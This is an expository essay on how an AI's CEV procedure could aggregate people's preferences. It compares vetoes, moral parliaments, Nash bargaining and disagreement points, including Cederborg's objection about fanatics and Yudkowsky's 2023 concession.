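Cederborg favours a narrower protection than a universal veto. He argues that each person must have meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. Dave, for example, would have a say in whether the AI adopts Bob's wish to see him punished. Cederborg considers this protection necessary for safety, but far from sufficient.

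An alternative is to draw a boundary around each person and forbid the AI to cross it. *Agent membranes and formalizing safety* compares such boundaries to a bacterium's membrane, a nation's borders, and a mind's defences against manipulation. It quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. An AI could then respect someone without first working out everything she wants.

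*A necessary Membrane formalism feature* argues that a boundary around a person, Dave, does not reliably protect him if a clever AI in the same environment already wants to hurt him. The AI could leave Dave's body and mind untouched and torment beings he cares about instead. The boundary would therefore have to cover the earlier decision in which the AI's preferences about Dave are chosen.

Harsanyi and Cederborg deal differently with the majority of 51 who would mildly like to see the other 49 harmed. Harsanyi would discard that wish as hostile, which requires the designer to define hostility. Cederborg would give the 49 a say over it, so the designer need not decide whether the majority's motive is cruelty or justice. Most kind wishes would still take effect, because few people refuse them.

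The protection is weaker against side effects. The sixty who favour plan A want to develop land, and their wish doesn't refer to the ten, but the plan leaves each of the ten 20 points worse off. If the designer extends the rule to every wish that affects someone, the rule starts to resemble a universal veto, since almost any large plan affects everyone.

A scheme that gives people a say over wishes about themselves also has to handle dangerous people. A wish to have a murderer restrained is about the murderer, who would presumably reject it. If he can veto it, his victims suffer, but if he has only one vote among eight billion, he has almost no influence over what happens to him. The AI could sensibly act on the victims' wishes about their own safety instead, but then one person's say over herself can justify restraining someone else, and the designer needs a rule for when it does.

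Cederborg goes further and claims that without this influence, a person has no reason to expect the AI to want to help him rather than hurt him. This is too strong, because if most people mildly wish strangers well, Dave has a fairly good reason to expect the sum of their wishes to favour him. But he has no protection if he is wrong about them, and he needs that protection more as the AI's power grows.

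### Yudkowsky and the libertarian

Infants are a hard case for any scheme that gives people control over wishes about themselves. Yudkowsky was inclined to let a large majority overrule them. His willingness to let majorities interfere put him at odds with Christian Rovner, a questioner who described himself as a pure libertarian and disliked the idea that CEV could coerce individuals.

Yudkowsky replied that Rovner believed some acts are wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, but that an AI could learn about such rights only from people who believe in them. If most of humanity didn't believe in them, the majority might win. He asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. "Not over me, but over themselves," Rovner answered. Yudkowsky pointed out that this describes a particular system in which each individual's volition governs that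 individual, and that programmers who built it would be choosing it for all humankind. Rovner said he thought he understood, but it still felt uncomfortable.

Yudkowsky objected to starting with individual volitions and letting anyone who wants majority decisions opt in. He argued that the programmers would first have to define an individual, including whether chimpanzees count, and write the rules for how individuals affect one another. Under a collective procedure, a majority could correct the programmers' answer later. Under an individual one, he thought, nobody would have the authority to rewrite the shared rules, so a mistake would last forever. A collective procedure could also turn itself into an individual one, but not the other way around.

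He said that if the change were possible only in the other direction, he would have begun with individuals. He also conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion, despite this argument. He had once wanted to rule out all nonconsensual contact between people, but came to think this would destroy much of human nature. He was unsure, so he wanted to keep both possibilities open.

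Yudkowsky didn't trust himself to write a bill of rights, but he thought that one added by the AI's second procedure might bind every later system, even if people changed their minds. He expected the majority to say afterwards that the first procedure should never have put those rights to a vote.

A libertarian can answer that collective procedures can also produce irreversible changes. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a selfish majority might rewrite the procedure to exclude everyone else, who would then have no votes to reverse the decision. Moving from collective to individual rule requires the majority's permission, and the people who most need the move are those the majority wants to control.

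Individuals can also form collectives voluntarily. They can join a cooperative, agree to follow its majority decisions, and leave the rest of the world alone. Billions of people would probably never all join the same cooperative. Libertarians don't consider this a defect, because they don't think the agreement of most people justifies ruling the others.

Stopping people from ruling others also does not amount to ruling them. If the AI prevents 80% of humanity from disenfranchising the other 20%, the 80% keep their votes, their homes and control over their own lives, and lose only some power over the minority. In charging that Rovner would impose libertarianism on humankind, Yudkowsky treats this loss as comparable to the minority losing its vote.

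The libertarian can also question whether an off switch protects individuals well enough. Yudkowsky wrote that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," so his Last Judge could accept or reject the whole result but not change it. If the result were wonderful for most people and terrible for a few, the judge would have to allow the injustice or give up the benefits. A fixed right could remove the injustice and keep the benefits.

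Yudkowsky's best response is that "control over one's own life" settles fewer disputes than it seems to. The sixty may say that they are using land they share, while the ten say that plan A destroys their homes. Both groups can claim a right, and programmers who fixed the boundary in advance could get it permanently wrong. They could make the same mistake in deciding when an infant's refusal counts.

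This is a good argument against writing a complete libertarian constitution into the first procedure, but a weaker one against including a single right, such as a rule that no vote may take away anyone's vote in the next round. That right would leave the majority free to change the programmers' other choices, and would preserve the possibility of correction that Yudkowsky wanted. It would not protect people who keep their votes but lose every time. To protect them from torture, the designer would need to forbid torture outright, and if she defined it badly, no majority could correct the definition.

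## Bargaining in a moral parliament

A moral parliament is a model in which delegates for moral theories, or for people, bargain and vote with influence in proportion to their weight. Philosophers devised it for a single person who doesn't know which moral theory is true, and it later entered discussions of CEV. Bargaining lets people trade, whereas a veto only lets them block a plan. For example, a person who cares intensely about one decision and hardly at all about ten others might gladly give way on the ten to get her way on the one, and the people who care about the ten might agree.

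### One person's parliament

In *Moral uncertainty*, Nick Bostrom (2009) imagined a parliament in which each theory a person finds plausible has delegates in proportion to the chance that it is true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide.

In his example, someone gives a 10% chance to total utilitarianism and a 90% chance to egoism, the view that she should pursue only her own satisfaction. The egoist delegates get their way most of the time, but the utilitarian delegates can give up their influence over everything else in return for a concession on the issue they consider most important. She might then donate part of her income to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise live selfishly.

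Under ordinary majority voting, the ninety egoists would win every vote and have no reason to concede anything. Bostrom therefore had the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. Ten votes then seem to add 10 percentage points to an option's chance of winning, so the egoists have a reason to bargain for them. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, though the delegates don't know it, so the person never acts on something that hardly any delegate supported.

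Bostrom called the model a metaphor and admitted it left much open. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a forum post inviting readers to formalize the model together, also described it as under-specified.

### Votes that work like chances

Newberry and Ord (2021) filled in some details of Bostrom's proposal in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. They then vote believing that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, a rule known as proportional-chances voting. As in Bostrom's version, this belief is false, and the option with the most votes wins.

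A simpler alternative to a moral parliament is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. Someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism, split evenly among ten versions of it, and 10% confident in egoism would then follow egoism, because each version of utilitarianism gets only 9%. In a parliament of 100 delegates, allotted in proportion to her confidence, the 90 utilitarian delegates can vote together whether they form one party or ten.

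The other method is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. For each act, one multiplies its score on each theory by the chance that the theory is true, then adds up the results. This has the same form as adding up people's scores. It can be fanatical, meaning that a very unlikely theory dominates every decision because its stakes are so high. One such theory might hold that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person. In the parliament, an unlikely theory has few delegates however high its stakes are.

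Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliament with Kira, who is choosing her dinner.

| Delegates | View | Preferences |
|---:|---|---|
| 40 | Only human welfare matters | Pork pie, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry |
| 30 | Pigs matter too, but clams don't | Linguine, then curry, then pie |
| 20 | Eating pork is forbidden | Linguine or curry, then pie |
| 10 | All animals matter | Curry |

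If the parliament decides only this one dinner, it looks more likely to choose linguine than curry, although curry has been proposed as the most plausible choice because no delegate strongly objects to it. Seventy delegates prefer linguine to curry and another twenty don't mind, so only ten have any reason to hold out for curry, and they have nothing to offer the others in return. The ten would do better if the agenda also included something that mattered less to them and more to the others.

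Newberry and Ord expect the fictional lottery to protect minorities even though the plan with the most votes actually wins. This protection can fail in the habitat example. If the hundred people make no deal, plan A gets 60 votes, B gets 30 and C gets 10. A lottery with those odds is worth 3.1 points on average to A's sixty voters, so they would refuse to settle on plan B, which gives them only 2.

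Suppose the delegates make a smaller deal, in which the ten vote for B instead of C and four of the sixty join them. Plan A then has 56 votes and B has 44, and everyone prefers a lottery with those odds to the original one. But the AI carries out plan A because it has more votes. The ten thought they had reduced their risk of disaster from 60% to 56%, but the disaster happens anyway. Misleading delegates harms nobody if they are imaginary and represent moral theories, but if they represent people, those people have to live with the result.

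Newberry and Ord acknowledge other problems. Separate votes can produce a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox. A series of separate decisions can also turn out worse by every theory's standards than some other series. Deciding everything in one vote would avoid this but be impossibly complicated. Countries also disagree about how a parliament should work, so specifying the moral one may be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government.

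They also point out that the rival methods are equivalent to parliaments with different rules. Following the most likely theory gives the largest party absolute power. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness is equivalent to a parliament in which delegates score every option and may not make deals. So a designer who says her AI will use a moral parliament still has to choose an aggregation rule.

### From theories to people

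Yudkowsky's original CEV proposal, written five years before Bostrom's post, did not include the parliament. In 2010 Nick Tarleton restated CEV as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into a machine, and described parts of it that were still underspecified.

Muehlhauser and Williamson, in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, used a parliament to extrapolate one person's volition. They imagined simulating many versions of her that start from different times in her life and develop along different paths, then letting some of them vote and trade. This was partly a reply to the philosopher David Sobel, who had objected that an idealized person might have too many conflicting voices. In the discussion of their paper, a commenter who calls himself Eliezer, evidently Yudkowsky, answered that the only limit is how many voices one has the resources to model. He also called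 Bostrom's parliament "the best model yet offered".

Another commenter asked why people should accept a parliament for conflicts within one person when they do not accept it as the final answer to conflicts between persons. The problem is harder between separate people because a person may think all her possible selves have some claim to speak for her, but she need not think that about her neighbours.

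Thomas Cederborg claims that Yudkowsky repurposed Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament for CEV. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he describes that version as a parliament in which delegates for billions of people negotiate and vote on what the AI will do. His source is Arbital's page on CEV.

The page supports him only in part. Yudkowsky first cites the parliament there to illustrate how a few people with a strong preference could prevail over many with a weak one. Later he suggests settling disputes about animals "by e.g. a parliamentary-style model", in which people who care about animals spend part of their influence on protecting them. He offers the parliament as one possible method, and the original text includes neither a voting procedure nor the idea of treating votes as chances.

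Still, Yudkowsky relied on the parliament to reassure animal-rights activists, and he named no other way to weigh strong wishes against weak ones. In a note added in 2023, he agreed with Cederborg that bargaining should not start from a random-dictator baseline, in which one randomly chosen participant decides everything. He did not deny having proposed a parliament. Cederborg is therefore criticizing a method that Yudkowsky took seriously, though he overstates Yudkowsky's commitment to it.

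To fill in details, Cederborg also assumes a single vote on which successor AI to build, because separate votes could produce a cycle. He keeps the fiction about chances because any solid majority could otherwise do whatever it liked to everyone else. Beyond CEV, Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* for a parliamentary approach to aligning AI and suggest ways to develop and test it.

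### The Nash bargaining solution

A moral parliament's decision depends on how its members bargain. Hilary Greaves proposed using John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) then examined this approach in detail in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*.

The method starts from a disagreement point, the outcome bargainers expect if they reach no deal. Only options that leave everyone at least as well off as that are eligible, and lotteries count as options. The weighted Nash solution is the eligible option *x* that maximizes

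[*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁]^*w*₁ × [*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂]^*w*₂ × …

Here *u*₁(*x*) is the first party's average score for *x*, *d*₁ is its score for the disagreement point, and *w*₁ is its weight. Each bracket is one party's gain from the deal. When the parties are moral theories, each theory's weight is the chance that it is true. A designer who wants to treat a hundred people equally would give each a weight of 1/100.

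Nash showed that, with equal weights, this is the only solution that meets four conditions:

- No available alternative is better for someone and worse for no one.
- Changing the unit or the zero point of one person's scores makes no difference.
- People in identical positions gain equally.
- Removing an option that the bargainers did not choose makes no difference if the disagreement point stays the same.

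The habitat has three groups with weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. With the default as the disagreement point, everyone starts from 0, so the original scores are also the gains. A lottery could select plan B with probability *p* and plan C otherwise.

| Group | Weight | Average gain from the lottery | Gain at the Nash solution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 people | 0.6 | 1 + *p* | 1.38 |
| 10 people | 0.1 | 2 − 4*p* | 0.47 |
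| 30 people | 0.3 | 1 + 3*p* | 2.15 |

The product (1 + *p*)^0.6 × (2 − 4*p*)^0.1 × (1 + 3*p*)^0.3 is largest when *p* is about 0.38. The AI should therefore hold a lottery with a 38% chance of developing half the habitat and a 62% chance of opening it to visitors. Giving plan A or the default any chance would lower the product.

The ten have a large effect on this result. They would gain nothing on average at a 50% chance of plan B, which would make the product zero, so the chance must stay below 50%. Even if there were only one of them, alongside the same sixty and thirty, the chance of plan B would rise only to about 49%. Using the default as the disagreement point gives each person a veto over deals that leave her worse off on average. This is less restrictive than an ordinary veto, because the ten can accept some risk of plan B in exchange for a good chance of plan C.

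The strength of people's wishes matters only relative to their other wishes. If the AI multiplied all of the ten's scores by a thousand, every product would rise by the same factor, so the result wouldn't change. Nor would it change if only their −20 for plan A became −3, since the lottery would still exclude plan A.

### Trading one issue for another

When the parliament has only two options, the parties have nothing to trade. Greaves describes someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and a 10% chance that it is seriously wrong. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would probably require her to refrain. The bargaining method, with a random draw among the theories as the disagreement point, requires her to eat meat with a probability of 90%, however wrong it would be on the other theory.

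When bargaining covers more than one issue, the strength of preferences can matter. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who thinks utilitarianism and common-sense morality are equally likely to be true. She must either kill one person or let two die, and also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. The scores show how good each combination of choices is according to each theory.

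| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny makes the two decisions separately, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each, because the theories have equal weight and disagree on both. The four possible outcomes are then equally likely, and their average score is 0 under each theory.

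If she decides both questions together, she can follow each theory on the question where it has more at stake. On the utilitarian view, killing the one is only slightly better than letting two die, but funding the extinction work is much better than giving the money to the homeless. On the common-sense view, killing is much worse than letting die, but the homeless have only a slightly better claim to the money. The Nash solution is therefore to let two die and fund the extinction work, which scores 9 on both theories.

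Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this dependence on grouping as a defect. Nobody can consider all her life's decisions at once, so a usable method should give much the same answers when she considers fewer of them together. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness does this if the theories treat the issues as separable. In Jenny's case, adding the scores leads to letting two die and funding the extinction work, whether she decides the questions together or separately.

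This problem also applies to people, and whoever sets the agenda can exploit it. Suppose the hundred people also have to choose a site for a harbour, and the ten hardly care where it goes. If the parliament decides both matters together, the ten can concede the harbour in return for a smaller chance of plan B. A programmer who wants plan B could prevent that trade by separating the questions. Cederborg's single vote on a successor AI would allow every trade, but the delegates would have to settle everything at once and could not correct a bad bargain in a later vote.

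### How bargaining compares with adding

The Nash solution doesn't require comparing one theory's unit of value with another's. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as an advantage, since there may be no fact about how many broken promises equal one lost life. The advantage is weaker when the parties are people, because almost everyone would agree that a person with a broken leg is suffering more than one with a stubbed toe. An AI that could measure such differences would have to ignore them to follow the Nash solution.

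But ignoring them limits the power of someone who wants exactly one thing. Under variance normalization, she could outvote billions of people. Suppose instead that she bargains with everyone else on Earth, who all want the same alternative and would gain nothing from her favourite future. If all eight billion people have equal weight, and nobody gains anything without a deal, the Nash solution gives her favourite a chance of one in eight billion.

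A theory's weight in a moral parliament is the chance that it is true, but when the parties are people, nothing comparable determines how much influence each should have. A commenter on Arbital's page argues that if the purpose is to keep people cooperating, each should have enough influence to have no reason to break away. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which is a reason to expect them to resist. But the negotiation between idealized people is imaginary, and its designer need not reproduce the inequalities of a real one.

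Bargaining can also be less sensitive than adding scores to the presence of options that nobody would choose. A plan to flood the habitat can distort the scores under range normalization, but it doesn't affect the Nash solution if the default remains the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt warn that this depends on how one chooses the disagreement point. If it is each group's worst score among the available options, the Nash solution without the flood is a 20% chance of plan A and an 80% chance of plan B. Including the flood, which everyone scores at −20, changes the solution to plan B for certain. They also note that adding scores can avoid the problem if one ignores hopeless options when normalizing, so they call the two methods roughly equal in this respect.

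Newberry and Ord claim that a parliament is better at finding compromises. Suppose two theories each give their own best option 10 points, the other's best option 0, and a middle option 4. Adding weighted scores never selects the middle option, whatever the weights. But if the theories have equal numbers of delegates, the supposed lottery gives each side an even chance of 10 points, worth 5 on average. Delegates who judge gambles by their averages would refuse the compromise. If the middle option scored 6, they would accept it, but adding with equal weights would select it too.

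The Nash solution sometimes favours compromises that adding doesn't. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who has a fixed sum to give away and can't decide whether poverty or animal suffering matters more. If each extra dollar does as much good as the last, adding means he should give everything to one cause unless the two score exactly the same. Under the Nash solution, with each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point, he can divide the money in proportion to how likely he thinks each view is to be right.

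If bargaining recommends that a donor split his money between causes, it is equally acceptable under bargaining for him to hold a lottery in which each cause's chance of receiving the whole sum matches its share of the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that many people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery, and they count this against bargaining.

The objection is stronger when the parties are people. Suppose sixty people want to use a hall for music, forty want it for silent prayer, and each evening is worth the same to them. The Nash solution treats dividing the evenings 60 to 40 as no better than holding one draw with those odds and giving the hall to the winners forever. A designer could require the AI to share whatever can be shared and use lotteries only for the rest, but this would add a principle of fairness that the formula lacks.

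In the habitat, the Nash solution ranks a lottery above both of the plans it might select, which violates Harsanyi's premise that the AI's preferences follow expected utility theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not consider this an objection by itself. Among people it may even be a merit because, as Diamond argued, a lottery can be the fairest choice when it gives each person a chance. It is harder to see why moral theories deserve a fair chance, because theories have no lives that go better or worse.

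Greaves raises a further problem: when a theory values every outcome equally, its gain is always zero, so every product is zero and the formula can't rank the outcomes. If the party is an indifferent person, the designer can leave her out without making her worse off. But the designer can't do the same with Dave, the heretic, or Bob, who demands Dave's punishment. If the disagreement point is having no AI, no deal is acceptable to both men. Someone choosing among four or five moral theories may never face such a conflict, but it is far more likely among billions of people.

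Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, because of how it handles lotteries and the grouping of decisions. They think the most plausible argument for bargaining is that it resists fanaticism somewhat better, though not completely. The same mathematics applies to bargaining between people.

Suppose 99 people prefer plan X to plan Y by one point each, and one person prefers Y to X by one point. If they reach no deal, each of the 99 ends up 100 points worse off than under Y, while she ends up exactly as well off as under X. Let *q* be the probability of X. Each of the 99 then gains 100 + *q* from a deal, and she gains 1 − *q*. The weighted product, (100 + *q*)^0.99 × (1 − *q*)^0.01, is largest when *q* is zero, so the AI carries out Y for certain. One person in a hundred gets her way because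 failing to agree would leave her only one point worse off than under Y, but would leave each of the others 100 points worse off.

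## Choosing what happens if bargaining fails

In a real negotiation, circumstances usually determine what happens if the talks fail. For example, the strikers stay out, or the buyer keeps her money. Idealized people who negotiate inside an AI's model have no such circumstances, so the designer has to choose what happens if they don't agree (the disagreement point), and that choice can decide the result.

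### Four disagreement points for one habitat

So far the hundred people have bargained expecting the AI to leave the habitat alone if they fail to agree. Suppose it would instead pick one of them at random and carry out that person's favourite plan. Under this random-dictator baseline, plan A has a 60% chance, B has 30% and C has 10%. Its average value is 3.1 points for each of the sixty, 0.7 for each of the thirty and −12.4 for each of the ten.

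The ten now badly need a deal, and the sixty can do without one. If the AI carries out plan A with probability *q* and plan B otherwise, the weighted Nash solution maximizes

(2*q* − 1.1)^0.6 × (10.4 − 18*q*)^0.1 × (3.3 − 5*q*)^0.3.

Each bracketed term is one group's gain over the random draw. The product is largest when *q* is about 0.57, so the AI develops the whole habitat with 57% probability and half of it with 43% probability. Plan C, the more likely outcome when the default was the disagreement point, is no longer chosen.

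| If they fail to agree | Nash solution | Each of the 60 | Each of the 10 | Each of the 30 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The habitat is left alone | 38% B, 62% C | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Each group gets its own worst score | 20% A, 80% B | 2.4 | −5.6 | 3.0 |
| A random person decides | 57% A, 43% B | 3.1 | −12.3 | 1.1 |
| Plan A stays in place | A | 4.0 | −20.0 | −1.0 |

The last row applies if the habitat is already fully developed. The sixty then have their favourite plan and can refuse every change.

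Everyone's wishes and the formula are the same in every row. The guarantee that nobody does worse on average than at the disagreement point protects the ten in the first row, but in the third it ensures only that they average at least −12.4.

A random dictator still has some appeal because everyone has the same chance of deciding, and a small group keeps some influence that it would lose under majority vote. It is also the natural reading of what happens in Bostrom's parliament without a deal. Delegates there act as if an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so if each votes for her favourite, they expect the same lottery that a random dictator would produce.

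### Paying people not to do harm

Cederborg objects that this baseline rewards people who sincerely want to hurt others. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he imagines a tiny number of fanatics who consider everyone else a heretic and want the AI to punish heretics as severely as possible. They would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for the certainty of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates believe that even a few votes for the maximum punishment give it some chance. If they fear that chance enough, they will vote for the lesser punishment themselves.

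A hypothetical example shows how bad the lesser punishment could be. Suppose 1% of people are fanatics, a good future is worth 1 point to each heretic, and the maximum punishment is worth −10,000. Without a deal, a heretic has a 99% chance of the good future and a 1% chance of the maximum punishment, for an expected value of −99.01. Her delegate would accept a guaranteed punishment worth −99 instead. The fanatics would accept it too, as long as it gives them more than 1% of the satisfaction they would get from the maximum. The parliament could then vote unanimously for this punishment, even though almost everyone would dread it.

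Cederborg sees no limit to how bad the lesser punishment could be, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In his example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. A reader who reviewed the post thought a smaller example would have been clearer, and suggested that one sadist among five people sharing cake could cause the same problem.

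The argument depends on how bad the heretics think a future can get. If 1% of people are fanatics, a worst possible future of −10,000 is enough to make −99 acceptable. If only one person in a billion is a fanatic, the worst possible future has to be −100 billion. Someone whose dread levels off, so that no future is more than a thousand times as bad for her as a good one is good, would concede almost nothing to so few fanatics. Nobody knows whether extrapolated people's dread levels off like this.

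In the versions of the parliament from Bostrom and from Newberry and Ord, the heretics also make concessions to avoid a punishment that can't happen, because only 1% of delegates support it and it would lose the actual vote. The delegates' false belief about chances was meant to make large parties take small ones into account, but here it makes the heretics concede to delegates who want to torture them.

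Cederborg still thinks the baseline works well for its original purpose, helping one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. People seldom give any credence to a theory on which the only goal is to make things as bad as possible by the standards of the other theories. A population of billions is much more likely to include somebody with that goal.

### Yudkowsky's concession

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. His example has 99% of people who value a good future at +1 and hell at −100, and 1% who would like to create hell for everyone but themselves. Under a random dictator, the majority can expect

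0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

That is slightly worse than getting nothing. The majority would therefore rather let the 1% have all the resources, as long as the 1% don't use them to create hell. Yudkowsky concluded that the 1% could "steal the entire future", and that this was more than enough reason to reject the baseline. He added that anyone who can't reliably see the problem isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and said this might include him.

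The example depends on what he calls negative skew, meaning that the same resources can do people far more harm than good. If hell were only as bad as a good future is good, the majority's baseline would be 0.98, and it would give up at most 2% of the resources. The result also depends on how many people want hell. If one person in a thousand did, the baseline would be about 0.9, and the majority would give up at most 10%.

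Yudkowsky's calculation gives the most that the majority would pay. What it does pay depends on how the two sides bargain, and the weighted Nash solution needs one more number, which his note doesn't supply: how much the 1% want hell compared with owning everything. Call this *h*, and let owning all the resources be worth 1 to them. If the majority wins the draw, they get nothing, so their baseline is 0.01*h*. If they receive a share *s* of the resources under a deal that rules out hell, the Nash solution maximizes

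(1.01 − *s*)^0.99 × (*s* − 0.01*h*)^0.01,

and the answer, up to a limit of 1, is *s* = 0.0101 + 0.0099*h*.

| Value of hell to the 1%, compared with owning everything | Their share of the resources |
|---:|---:|
| The same | 2% |
| 10 times as much | 11% |
| 50 times as much | 51% |
| 100 times as much | 100% |

So the 1% take everything only if they want hell about as strongly as the majority fears it. If they value it only as much as being rich, they get twice their proportional share, which is unfair but not catastrophic. The majority's fear limits how much it will concede, but how much it actually concedes depends mainly on what the 1% give up by agreeing.

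The worst case occurs when *h* is above 101, just beyond the range of the table. The 1% then values a one-in-a-hundred chance of creating hell more than all the resources the majority could offer, so there is no deal that both sides prefer to the draw. An AI that took its disagreement point literally would carry out the draw, with a 1% chance of creating hell.

These results assume linear utility, meaning each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last. If the 1% instead had diminishing returns, they would settle for less. With square-root utility, for example, a quarter of the resources would be worth half as much to them as the whole, and their share at *h* = 50 would fall from about half to about a quarter.

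The results also depend on a more important assumption, that the 99% agree on what a good future is. Suppose instead that 99 people would each keep everything if they won the draw, while the hundredth would create hell, which he values only as much as owning everything. Each of the 99 then has a 1% chance of +1, a 1% chance of −100, and otherwise gets nothing, for an average of −0.99. With equal weights, the Nash solution gives the hundredth person all the resources. The others get nothing, but this is 0.99 better for them than the draw, and he also gains 0.99. If the 99 had been united, he would have received only 2%.

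### What a different baseline costs

The simplest remedy is to make the status quo the outcome if bargaining fails. If everyone's baseline in Yudkowsky's example is zero, the Nash solution gives the 1% exactly 1% of the resources, however much they would have enjoyed hell, because they no longer get extra resources for giving up a chance they never had.

A status-quo baseline preserves whatever advantages people start with. If one farmer owns a hundred acres and another owns none, and each acre is worth the same to both, the Nash solution splits a hundred new acres equally, leaving one farmer with 150 acres and the other with 50.

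It also doesn't stop spiteful people from gaining by their spite if they mind other people's good fortune. A commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, another of Cederborg's posts, imagined nine heretics and one fanatic with a button that can produce twenty cakes. The fanatic dislikes each cake that a heretic gets as much as he likes getting one himself. The commenter suggested giving the fanatic eleven cakes and each heretic one, which he called better than the random-dictator result but not especially fair. This is also the Nash solution when everyone has equal weight and the disagreement point is no new cake. If the fanatic weren't spiteful, the same solution would give him two cakes.

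He would get more if he were more spiteful. If he minded each heretic having cake three times as much as he liked having it himself, he would get fifteen and a half cakes and the others would get half a cake each.

Davidad proposed going further by combining a random draw with the limit to Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. Whoever wins the draw may choose only such an improvement, so a fanatic who won could not choose hell. In Yudkowsky's example, he could still take all the new resources, so the 1% would again end up with 1% of them on average.

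Suppose people in the habitat judge lotteries by their average value. If one of the sixty or the thirty won the draw, the best permitted choice would be an even lottery between B and C, because any higher chance of B would leave the ten worse off than the default. If one of the ten won, she would choose C. Overall, there is a 45% chance of B and a 55% chance of C, and no further deal could improve on that for everyone. The ten are far safer than under an unrestricted random dictator.

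The drawback is that the set of Pareto improvements may be empty if even one person demands a punishment that another refuses. Cederborg also warns against loosening the rules until something qualifies, because he thinks people who can only just be bribed would then dominate the outcome. The cake example partly supports him, since the fanatic's share grows with his spite until nothing can satisfy him. But only someone very spiteful can claim nearly everything, and Cederborg doesn't estimate how many such people there are.

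Another remedy is to remove chance from the parliament, so that delegates know the largest vote will win. Small groups get their influence from chance, and the parliament can't limit that influence to harmless groups. Without chance, the 1% in Yudkowsky's example would have nothing to bargain with, but neither would a harmless 1% who wanted only to keep a small piece of land. Cederborg rejects this remedy because it would restore the power of solid majorities, such as the 51 who would mildly enjoy harming the 49.

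Cederborg would rather change which preferences count. Under his modified rule, the AI ignores a preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of counting it. The fanatics' delegates could then no longer threaten the heretics with the maximum punishment, because the AI would ignore the fanatics' wish to punish them. In Yudkowsky's example, the rule leaves the 1% with their 1% chance of owning everything, which is worth 1% of the resources.

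The first exception could cause trouble because a fanatic may believe that punishment will save Steve's soul, and so regard it as a kindness. Cederborg expects any common-sense reading to exclude such cases, and extrapolation might correct the belief if it is a factual mistake. The rule also does not guard against side effects, so a random-dictator baseline would still give the ten in the habitat a 57% chance of disaster.

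### Threats and sincere wishes

Yudkowsky's note is about people who really want to create hell, not people who say they do to improve their bargaining position. Someone who makes a threat proposes a harmful act he would rather not carry out, hoping that others will make concessions to prevent it. If others never make concessions, he has no reason to threaten, but a person who sincerely wants to do harm will still want to.

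A random-dictator baseline is fairly safe against empty threats. If a man who only pretended to want hell won the draw, he would have nobody left to extort, so he would do what he really wanted. An AI that had extrapolated him correctly would predict this and give his threat no weight. The baseline is still vulnerable to a man who sincerely wants hell, because the AI would correctly predict that he would choose it.

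Bargaining theorists have mostly worked on threats. Yudkowsky has suggested a way to refuse unfair demands without ruining every negotiation. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100, Bob thinks an equal split is fair, and Alice demands $60. Bob can accept her demand with a probability slightly below five sixths. Alice then expects slightly less than $50, so she gains nothing by demanding more than Bob thinks fair, and they still usually reach a deal. This relies on Alice wanting the money, so it doesn't deter a fanatic who gets a chance at what he wants most if talks break down.

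Many standard solutions reward threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, describes a family of such solutions in which an imaginary fight between two coalitions determines each player's share. Each coalition tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's. The simplest is the CoCo ("cooperative-competitive") value, which applies when players can pay each other.

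Suppose Bob has two options. The first gives him 4 points and Alice none, and the second gives him 3 and Alice 5. They should choose the second, which has the larger total, and divide the 8 points. The CoCo value gives each of them half, then moves from Alice to Bob half of the largest lead he could get over her if they competed. That lead is 4, so he gets 6 and she gets 2. If Bob also had a machine that could make Alice lose 20 points without losing any himself, his largest lead would be 24. He would then get 16 and she would get −8, even if he never used the machine.

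Diffractor's later ROSE value avoids this. ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction", because the players take turns in a random order claiming what they can add to a deal. The value averages the results over the possible orders. In this example, where Alice can do nothing except pay, Bob gets what he would have had by pursuing his own interest, and Alice gets the rest.

| | CoCo value (Bob, Alice) | ROSE value (Bob, Alice) |
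|---|---:|---:|
| No machine | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Bob has the machine but gains nothing by using it | 16, −8 | 4, 4 |
| Bob has the machine and using it is worth 10 to him | 19, −11 | 10, −2 |

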